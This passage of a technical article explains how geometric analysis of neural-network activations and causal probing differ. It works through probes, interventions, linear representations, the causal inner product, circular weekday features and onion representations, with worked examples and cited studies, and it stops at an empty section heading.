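# Representation geometry and causal probing: what each assumes about a neural network, and where each goes wrong

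## What do geometric analysis and causal probing measure?

A deep neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which the next layer takes in. The last layer produces the network's output, such as the next word of a text or a label for a picture. The list that a layer produces for one input to the network is called an activation. If the list holds 4,096 numbers, the activation is a point h in a 4,096-dimensional space, and ten thousand inputs give a cloud of ten thousand points. Training adjusts the layers to produce the right outputs, but nobody decides in advance what the intermediate activations should represent.

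Researchers have to infer what a network has learned from its activations. They usually start with a concept, which is a property of the input or of the network's state, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. There are two families of methods for finding it. Geometric analysis studies how the activations are arranged in their space, including which inputs land near each other, in which directions the activations vary most, and whether a flat boundary separates sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones. Causal probing changes an activation partway through a run (an intervention), lets the rest of the network continue, and records what happens to the output. Geometric analysis is observational and causal probing is experimental, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

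### Where the geometric approach comes from

The idea that meanings have positions in a space is older than deep learning. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces it to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who in the early 1950s had people rate concepts like "dictator" on scales such as kind to cruel. Each concept's ratings served as its coordinates. Later systems computed coordinates from large bodies of text, on the principle that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings.

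The best-known result in this line is word-vector arithmetic. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a network to predict words and extracted one vector per word. They found that "apple" minus "apples" gives nearly the same vector as "car" minus "cars". To complete an analogy (a is to b as c is to what?), they computed b − a + c and picked the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands very close to "queen". Their best vectors got 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical analogies right, while guessing would get far less than 1%. These constant offsets between words suggest the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces of activation space.

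Neuroscientists turned to geometry for a different problem, which was how to compare a brain with a computer model when nobody knows which neuron corresponds to which unit. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed presenting the same stimuli to both systems and computing, for each system, how dissimilar every pair of activity patterns is. A hundred stimuli give a 100-by-100 table for each system. Because the rows and columns stand for stimuli, not neurons, researchers can compare the two tables directly.

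The table describes how well a system's activity distinguishes the stimuli, but it leaves out the roles of individual neurons, as Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) explain in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*. Rotating the whole cloud of points leaves every distance unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list such rotations among the changes that similarity measures often ignore by design. They also warn that networks with seemingly similar representations can produce different outputs, and vice versa.

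Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard tool for looking at a single cloud of points. It first finds the direction along which the points spread out most. Each later direction is at right angles to the earlier ones and covers as much of the remaining spread as possible. Each direction, or component, accounts for a share of the total variance, which is the average squared distance of the points from their centre. Analysts commonly plot the first two or three components and drop the rest, which is reasonable if the directions with the most variance are also the most important.

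### Probes, and the gap between readable and used

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations. In the procedure that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes, researchers train a network f on its own task, freeze it, collect its activations at some layer, and train a second model g to predict the concept z from them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to follow what happens from layer to layer, and observed that the classes became easier to separate with depth. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in activation space. This makes it a geometric tool, and much causal probing starts with one because researchers can intervene on a direction.

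One doubt about probes is that a flexible enough classifier can learn a task from almost any input that identifies the word, so a high score may reflect the classifier's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, kept the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe can only succeed at this by memorising words. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the gap between real and random was 4.5 points for the small network and 26 for the linear probe. Comparing gaps instead of accuracy can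 also reverse a ranking. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second, but the second gave the larger gap.

Hewitt and Liang called this gap selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents the control task as the baseline for probe accuracy and takes a large gap to mean that the representation encodes the concept. Work on interventions, including *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), instead uses "selectivity" for how little an intervention changes concepts other than the intended one.

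That reading slightly overstates what the gap shows. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the random task does not resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested whether the probe learns the random tags entirely by itself, in which case its score should not depend on which network supplied the activations. The score dropped substantially when the experimenters swapped the trained network for a randomly initialised one. The gap therefore measures the probe and the representation together. It is a sensible way to choose between probes, but a weaker basis for judging the network.

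Even a perfect probe would leave the other doubt, that a network can encode a concept in its activations without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built a case where they knew the concept was useless. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any judgement. Then they probed for tense on ordinary sentences. The probe was 82.8% accurate on one network and 82.9% accurate on the same architecture trained on the same amount of ordinary data, with chance at 50%. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors they had used to initialise the networks. When they started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell steeply, from 84% to 60% in the simplest architecture.

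Belinkov attributes the problem to the order of operations. When researchers train the probe, the original network's task is no longer involved, so the probe's score measures a correlation between activations and the concept. Causal probing grew out of this criticism. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) defines it as intervening on the representations that probes detect and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

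Early results were mixed. Belinkov describes a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on examples that test subject–verb agreement, so the probe had found something the model used. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues instead deleted concepts from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. They trained a linear probe for a concept, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

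Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random removal cut it only to 89.7%. Probes found the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, yet removing that information left word prediction at 94.2% and 94.3%, slightly above the original 94.0%. Across the six concepts that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with importance to word prediction, though six is a small sample. But removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about a point when the experimenters masked the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training. They also intervened on the last layer, and they suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

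### A toy example

A network with two numbers in its activation is enough to show how a concept can be readable in one place and used in another. Let a concept z be +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half. At some layer the activation is

h = (3z, z),

and the rest of the network simply outputs the second coordinate. Only two activations ever occur, (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the outputs are 1 and −1.

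The first coordinate dominates a geometric analysis of this layer because its variance is 9, compared with 1 for the second. PCA gives a single component that carries all the variance, along the direction (3, 1), about 18 degrees from the first coordinate's axis. The distance between the two activations is √40, or about 6.3. Deleting the second coordinate, the only one that affects the output, only reduces the distance to 6.

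Probing doesn't reveal the problem either. A probe that uses only the sign of the first coordinate is always right, and so is one that uses only the sign of the second. If a researcher trains a linear probe on both coordinates by gradient descent, with all weights starting at zero, every step is a multiple of (3, 1), so the final weights point in that direction too. For the activation (3, 1), the first coordinate then contributes nine times as much to the probe's score as the second (3 × 3 compared with 1 × 1).

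Interventions give a different picture. The table starts from an input with z = +1.

| Intervention | Activation | Output | Occurs naturally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| Flip the first coordinate | (−3, 1) | 1 | No |
| Flip the second coordinate | (3, −1) | −1 | No |
| Flip both | (−3, −1) | −1 | Yes |

Flipping the coordinate that holds nine tenths of the variance does nothing. Flipping the small one reverses the output.

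The last column matters as much as the one before it, because both informative experiments ran the network on an activation that no input produces. In natural activations the first coordinate is always three times the second, so neither (−3, 1) nor (3, −1) occurs. This is harmless here because the rule "output the second coordinate" applies to every point in the plane. But in a real network, such an activation may switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

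Using only natural activations would avoid the risk, but it would also make the question unanswerable. Suppose a second network has exactly the same activations, but its output is one third of the first coordinate. On every natural input, both networks output z, and their PCA plots, distance tables and probes are identical. To tell them apart, a researcher has to either read the later weights directly, which is easy here but hard in a network with billions of weights, or intervene to change one coordinate without changing the other.

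Trained networks show the same mismatch between variance and importance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one). It learned both perfectly and computed both answers from its second-to-last layer by the same kind of linear step. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the top components shows clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one. The easy feature did affect the output, unlike the first coordinate in the toy example, but it would be wrong to conclude from the plot that the hard feature did not.

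### Three claims about a concept

Statements that a network "represents" a concept often conflate three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that one can read the concept from the activation. A stronger claim is that the network uses the concept, so changing its value in the activation changes the output accordingly. The strongest is that the network uses the concept in the form the researcher identified, meaning that later layers read it from that same direction, subspace or coordinate.

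Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) sets three conditions for an activation to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activation could in principle misrepresent the property. The first two correspond to reading and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the need for the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. Neither position settles the question of form, on which geometry and intervention most often conflict.

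Probes with suitable controls, clusters and distance tables are evidence that a concept can be read from the activations. In the toy example, both coordinates rightly pass these tests. Evidence that the network uses the concept has to come from changing the activations. Flipping both coordinates at once reverses the output and has the advantage of ending at a natural activation. But it would also reverse the output in the second network, where the output depends on the first coordinate. It therefore shows that the layer carries z onward, but not which coordinate the output depends on. Moving the activation along the main PCA axis from (3, 1) to (−3, −1) has the same limitation. The output reverses, and a researcher could easily credit the whole axis with an effect that came entirely from its smaller component. To support a claim about form, one experiment has to change the proposed part and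 hold the rest fixed, and another has to change the rest and hold the proposed part fixed. These experiments are the two middle rows of the table, where the activations are unnatural.

Information that can be read from a network's activations may have little effect on its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for relations between a category and its members in four language models. Linear methods could recover the relations in all four, but in Qwen3 14B, changing the activation along the directions they found often had only a weak effect on the predicted words. Being able to read information from a layer is also weak evidence of where the network uses it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe along a single axis was informative throughout the first sixteen layers of Chameleon-7B,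 while intervening along that axis had its largest effect at one of them.

A failed intervention needs the same care, because a network may use a concept in some form other than the one removed. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the latest bracket still open. Probes could decode how deep the nesting was and how far apart brackets lay in the nesting structure, but removing the directions they had found made almost no difference. In a transformer, attention links let one position in the text draw on another. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the single link from the closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points,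 while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. Further interventions, on the quantities from which the network computes its attention links, indicated that the depth and distance directions did help set up the crucial link. The removal tests therefore showed that the networks didn't need these directions in the form that was removed, but not that the networks made no use of them.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The probe's direction as a whole was already known to influence the model's answers, and they asked which of its components were responsible. They split activations into components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each lined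 up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top hundred features in the two rankings had only twelve in common.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it for 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The shared features had a larger effect partly because Tiwari and colleagues chose them for their influence on the answer, so the results for the probe-only features are more informative. Removing those shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones did, but changed far fewer answers. It still flipped more answers than removing random features, so alignment with the probe was weak evidence that a feature affected the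 answer.

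## What does geometric analysis assume?

An analyst who uses a plot of activations to support a claim about the network makes four assumptions. The first is that the sampled inputs cover the concept, so that more inputs would not change the geometry. The second is that distances and angles in activation space are meaningful. The third is that the concept has the shape the method looks for, and the fourth is that structure that stands out in the data matters for what the network computes.

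### Covering the concept

The results of geometric analysis can depend heavily on the inputs, as word-vector arithmetic shows. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that arithmetic on GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. A researcher who had seen only the first test would have thought the vectors far more regular than they are.

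Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map from a subject to a related object tends to exist when the two often occur together in the training text, like a country and its capital. It tends not to exist for rarer pairs, like a company and its chief executive. A sample of famous facts would therefore make the network look more linear than it is.

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is definite only if it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a distribution of inputs. By their definition, a layer represents a feature linearly if some linear function of its activations predicts the feature with an average error, over that distribution, no larger than a tolerance the researcher sets. They treat the claim that the network uses the representation as separate.

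Most statements of the linear representation hypothesis are loose. The strong version holds that every feature a network uses is a direction, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak version holds that only some features are directions, and no counterexample can refute it because any feature that isn't a direction could be an exception. Lee and colleagues find that most of the literature relies on the weak version, often to justify using linear tools on layers and features that nobody has tested.

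### Three meanings of "linear"

A language model represents the text so far as a vector λ, the activation at its last layer, and each word y in its vocabulary as a vector γ(y). The word vectors make up the unembedding matrix. The model scores each possible next word y by computing the dot product λ·γ(y), called the word's logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)).

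Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that researchers use "linear representation" to mean three different things. The oldest is the constant offset behind word-vector arithmetic, in which γ("queen") − γ("king") is parallel to γ("woman") − γ("man"). The second is that a linear probe can read a concept from λ. The third is that adding a steering vector to λ changes one concept in the output and no others.

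Simple algebra links word differences to probes. The log of the odds of "queen" over "king" is the difference between their logits:

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·γ("queen") − λ·γ("king") = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

If all male–female word pairs differ by positive multiples of one direction γ_W, then these log odds are always a positive multiple of λ·γ_W, so γ_W is automatically a linear probe for the concept. A probe trained on texts can differ from γ_W because it also picks up coincidences in its training data. If the French texts in that data happened to be mostly about men, the probe might use signs of French to detect men.

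Steering a concept is more demanding than reading it, because adding a vector v to λ changes the log odds for every concept W in proportion to v·γ_W. A steering vector for W therefore needs a positive dot product with γ_W and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that should stay the same. The direction used to read W, γ_W, may not meet the second condition. For example, if γ_W = (1, 0) and another concept Z has γ_Z = (1, 1), adding γ_W raises the log odds for both concepts, while adding (1, −1) raises them only for W.

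### Why the model does not fix ordinary angles

Researchers often measure how similar two concept directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. Park and colleagues point out that the model's outputs do not determine these angles. Take any invertible matrix A. Replace every word vector γ by Aγ and every context vector λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Every logit stays the same:

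(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ.

For example, let A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], so that A⁻ᵀ = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], and take a vocabulary of two words.

| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| First word vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second word vector | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Context vector | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Logits | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Angle between the word vectors | 90° | 45° |

The cosine has changed from 0 to about 0.71, but the two models give identical next-word probabilities after every text. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it has the same value for both sets of angles.

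Any such transformation keeps parallel vectors parallel, flat subspaces flat and of the same dimension, and linearly separable classes separable. It can change angles, lengths and variances. For example, multiplying one coordinate of the word vectors by ten and dividing the same coordinate of the context vectors by ten leaves every output unchanged. But it multiplies that coordinate's variance in the word vectors by a hundred, which could move it to the top of a PCA ranking.

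A particular training run could still produce meaningful angles. But the outputs are not evidence that it has, so anyone who interprets the angles needs some other reason to trust them.

### The causal inner product

An inner product, such as the dot product, is a rule that turns two vectors into a number, and so defines lengths and angles. The model does not determine which inner product to use, so Park and colleagues chose one that puts "causally separable" concepts, meaning those that can vary independently, at right angles. Language and sex are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. Changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because a word cannot change into both languages at once.

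An inner product that satisfies the principle is a causal inner product. Park and colleagues estimate it as

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors in the vocabulary. It records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

The inverse covariance cancels the effect of A. Suppose that, in a larger vocabulary, the original word vectors have the identity matrix as their covariance. After the transformation above, the covariance is AAᵀ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and its inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. With this inverse in the middle, the inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0, so the two vectors are orthogonal again. Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse gives (1, −1), which is the clean steering vector from the earlier example. Park and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W is in general a steering vector for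 W, so pairs of words are enough to construct one.

Those assumptions are strong. They require as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, which is 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model that Park and colleagues tested. The values of separable concepts also have to be uncorrelated across the vocabulary, with a rare word counting as much as "the". Learning that a word is French, for example, should not help to predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Even if these assumptions hold, the principle leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose them.

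Their experiments covered 27 concepts, including verb forms, pairs of languages, and the contrast between common and rare synonyms. For each concept, they averaged the differences over all word pairs but one and checked how well the left-out pair's difference lined up with the average. For 26 of the concepts, the left-out pairs lined up much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

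Most pairs of concept directions were also nearly at right angles under the causal inner product, and most of the exceptions were pairs of related concepts, such as two verb forms. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles too.

The predictions about probes and steering are more informative. The French-to-Spanish direction, derived only from word pairs, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction did not. Adding the male-to-female steering vector to the activation for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". At the strongest setting, "king" was no longer among the top five. The steering did not affect capitalisation, since the odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same.

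These theorems concern only the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that experimenters usually find the clearest linear structure, and the most effective steering, in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained the mismatch.

Some independent evidence suggests that the choice of inner product matters in practice. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on word vectors learned no meaningful features unless the experimenters first rescaled the vectors to have identity covariance. After that rescaling, the ordinary dot product is the causal inner product.

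*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another reasonable choice, the Fisher information metric, which measures the distance between two nearby activations by how much the predicted probabilities differ. For a softmax, this is also the covariance of the word vectors, but with each word weighted by its current probability instead of equally. Replacing γ by Aγ and λ by A⁻ᵀλ leaves this distance unchanged as well. Two activations can be close under the Fisher metric but far apart under the equally weighted one, because a large change in the logits of very unlikely words hardly affects the prediction. A researcher still has to decide whether differences in logits or in predicted probabilities matter.

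### Circles for weekdays and months

A single direction naturally represents a concept that has two values or comes in degrees. Days of the week are harder to represent this way because they form a cycle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions at once. They first had to distinguish these from several one-dimensional features that a researcher happens to plot together.

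They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, in either of two ways. In the first, a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude might be. In the second, the feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and b is constant in one of them, so that case takes up fewer dimensions. Separate directions for separate breeds of dog are an example. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

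A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are not independent under any rotation of the axes, because knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other. No straight line contains an arc of the circle either, because a line meets a circle in at most two points.

Real data never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. One is the smallest amount of information that a carries about b under any rotation. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line. Seven tight clusters on a circle look more reducible on the band score than an evenly filled circle, because a band through two of them contains two sevenths of the data. The scores measure how reducible a feature is, and the researcher decides where to set the cutoff.

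To search for such features, they took the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and grouped those that pointed in similar ways. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. In plots, the weekdays and months appeared in calendar order around a circle.

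Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and intervened on the activation at "Monday". They reduced the activations to their top five principal components and trained a linear probe to map these onto a circle, with day k at the angle 2πk/7. They then moved the activation to the position of another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the problems. In early layers, this intervention shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation at that word, and usually more than replacing all five components.

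The researchers replaced the rest of the activation with an average because a network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, which would interfere with the test. The test therefore shows that the position on the circle is enough for the model to determine which day to count from, but not that the model normally uses nothing else.

A researcher who describes weekdays by a circle assumes that the angle represents the day. Engels and colleagues tested this by setting the activation to a grid of angles and distances from the centre, and Mistral's answers suggested that it does use the angle to determine the day. Treating the circle as continuous also assumes that the points between Monday and Tuesday represent something. They found some evidence for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday.

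Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but concluded that the model has seven separate states. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They also gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next day on the circle. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance outside the circle's plane, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside that plane.

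To test whether the gaps between the days just reflect a narrow choice of prompts, Gupta and colleagues collected nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. At first the activations for each day were widely scattered. The researchers then put all seven days into every excerpt in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removed whatever the context contributed to all days alike. This left seven clusters and reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either, because sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" pulled the activation towards the centre rather than around the edge.

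This makes the continuous interpretation of the weekday circle unlikely in the models studied. It is weaker evidence about other circles, because weekday names are discrete, whereas a concept such as hue is continuous.

### When do distances along a curve mean something?

A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved set of points, such as a circle, on or near which natural activations lie. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) works out when distances along a manifold match distances between the values of a concept. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For the years 1900 to 1999, the distance between years x and y could be |x − y|, and for hues it could be the shorter way around the colour wheel.

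The weaker hypothesis is that a concept's values map one to one and continuously onto their representations. The manifold then has the same topology as the concept. A cycle of hues becomes a closed loop and a range of years becomes a curve with two ends, though either may be bent or stretched.

To recover distances as well, Modell and colleagues add a second hypothesis. For values that are close together, the cosine between their representations has to be a smooth function g of the squared distance d² between the values, and it has to fall as the distance grows. They scale all representations to length 1. The squared straight-line distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. Close to zero, the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance is about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Every short step along the manifold is thus the same multiple of the corresponding step in the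 concept. Adding up the steps gives their theorem:

length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

The theorem is about distance along the curve, not straight-line distance. On a circle of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line and about 3.14 apart along the circle.

The tests gave mixed results. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances between them did not fit the ordinary calendar because recent years were further apart. When Modell and colleagues measured distance on the scale log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation with distance along the curve was 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901. They adopted the scale after the ordinary one had failed, so it is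 more a promising hypothesis than a confirmed prediction. In a separate model that turns whole texts into vectors, dates fitted a circular calendar well (0.97), but colours fitted the colour wheel only weakly.

A researcher who needs only the order of the years assumes the first hypothesis. A researcher who takes twice the distance along the curve to mean twice the difference assumes the second, as well as a particular scale for the concept. Both versions of the years have the same order, so they cannot be told apart by order alone.

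The method also depends on how the researcher prepares the data. For dates and colours, Modell and colleagues found that the distances matched only after they projected the data onto a few principal components, and the components they discarded often had clear structure of their own. They suspect that similarity in the model is richer than the simple distances they compared it with.

### Onion representations

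In the examples so far, a vector's direction or its position on a curve represents the concept. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small networks that use the vector's magnitude instead. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. A GRU reads one symbol at a time and keeps all its memory of the sequence in a single state vector. Networks of every size tested learned the task, with accuracies from 95% to 100%.

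Csordás and colleagues then tried to edit the state so that the network would repeat a different sequence. They compared three ideas about the state's form. For the first two rows of the table, they learned linear subspaces and replaced their contents with those from another sequence. For the last row, they added and subtracted learned symbol vectors, scaled according to position. The entries are the percentages of edits that worked.

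| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| One vector per symbol, scaled by position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The scaled vectors work as follows in a simplified version. Each symbol has one vector, whatever its position, and later positions get smaller multiples of it. The network stores the sequence c, a, b as

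h = v_c + 0.1v_a + 0.01v_b.

The largest term dominates, so the first output is c. The network feeds c back in as its next input and uses it to remove v_c from the state. That leaves 0.1v_a as the largest term, so the next output is a. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

No linear subspace can isolate the second position, because every position uses the same symbol vectors. The sequence c, c becomes 1.1v_c, which points in the same direction as c alone. An analyst who scaled all activations to length 1, a common first step, could not tell these two sequences apart. When Csordás and colleagues trained probes to output the whole sequence at once, both a linear probe and a small neural network failed on these states, but a probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time was 98% accurate.

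Small networks probably use onion representations because these need fewer directions. By Csordás and colleagues' count, a separate direction for every symbol in every position would require 300 directions in a state with only 64 numbers, while an onion requires 30.

The smallest networks are a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but it is unclear how far the result extends, because the larger GRUs learned linear subspaces and Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. An edit can also succeed even if it assumes the wrong shape. In the largest network (last column of the table), scaled vectors worked 94% of the time even though linear subspaces worked every time. Csordás and colleagues think their scaling rule was flexible enough to imitate the linear scheme. The results for the small networks are more conclusive because the linear edits failed there.

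### Is the prominent structure what the network uses?

GPT-2 has clear circles for weekdays and months, but Engels and colleagues found that it solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components of their groups of features, while the first component, which captures the most variation, reflected how strongly the feature was active.

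Less prominent directions can also matter, as in the toy example. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) ranks directions at the last layer by how much a change along them moves the logits overall, counting every word equally. The causal inner product measures length the same way, up to a constant. According to the title, the lowest-ranked directions matter more for prediction than their small effect on the logits would suggest.

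Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that although Llama-3.1-8B has the circles, it solves the calendar problems by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

They demonstrated this by copying part of the activation at layer 18 from one problem to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and these transfers worked about as often as the model normally gets months right. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, tended to produce 14, sometimes 114, and never a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, though both correspond to September. At the position where the model gives its answer, probes could not reliably find a circle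 for the resulting month or day until layers 22 to 25.

The circle can represent the day or month that a problem starts from without being the mechanism that calculates the answer. The intervention by Engels and colleagues is compatible with this, because they changed the starting day or month, and any method of calculation would then give a different answer.

Treating features as the units of computation is thus a fifth assumption. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an irreducible feature is purely statistical. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on the work with LLaMA-2, the speaker defines concepts as things that people can vary in the output, and adds that they need not have "an ontological status for the model". Features can also divide information differently from the way the network does. A network might store a playing card as one of four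 suits and one of thirteen ranks, which takes 17 features, while a large enough sparse autoencoder could learn 52 features, one for each card. All 52 would be easy to interpret, but the network would not use any of them as a unit of computation.

Statistical independence is not enough to identify the right units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a circuit with four binary inputs. B₁ records whether the first two inputs are equal, B₂ records whether the last two are equal, and the output records whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. One can also describe the same states with D₁, which is the same as B₁, and D₂, which records whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. The output is then a copy of D₂. Each pair can be computed from the other, and if the inputs are random, the variables within each pair are independent.

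The two descriptions differ only in what happens under intervention. Changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed always flips the output, but changing D₁ while holding D₂ fixed never does, because it changes both B₁ and B₂. Which variables count as the parts of the system depends on which changes one treats as basic. Geiger and colleagues therefore hold that what an internal state represents depends on its causal role in an algorithm the system carries out.

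## When does geometry misrepresent what a network computes?

A researcher who infers a computation from a plot or a distance table can go wrong in three ways. Many other arrangements of the activations might give the same outputs. The features that account for most of the variance may not matter most to the computation. The method of analysis may have produced the pattern regardless of what the network learned.

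### One function, many arrangements

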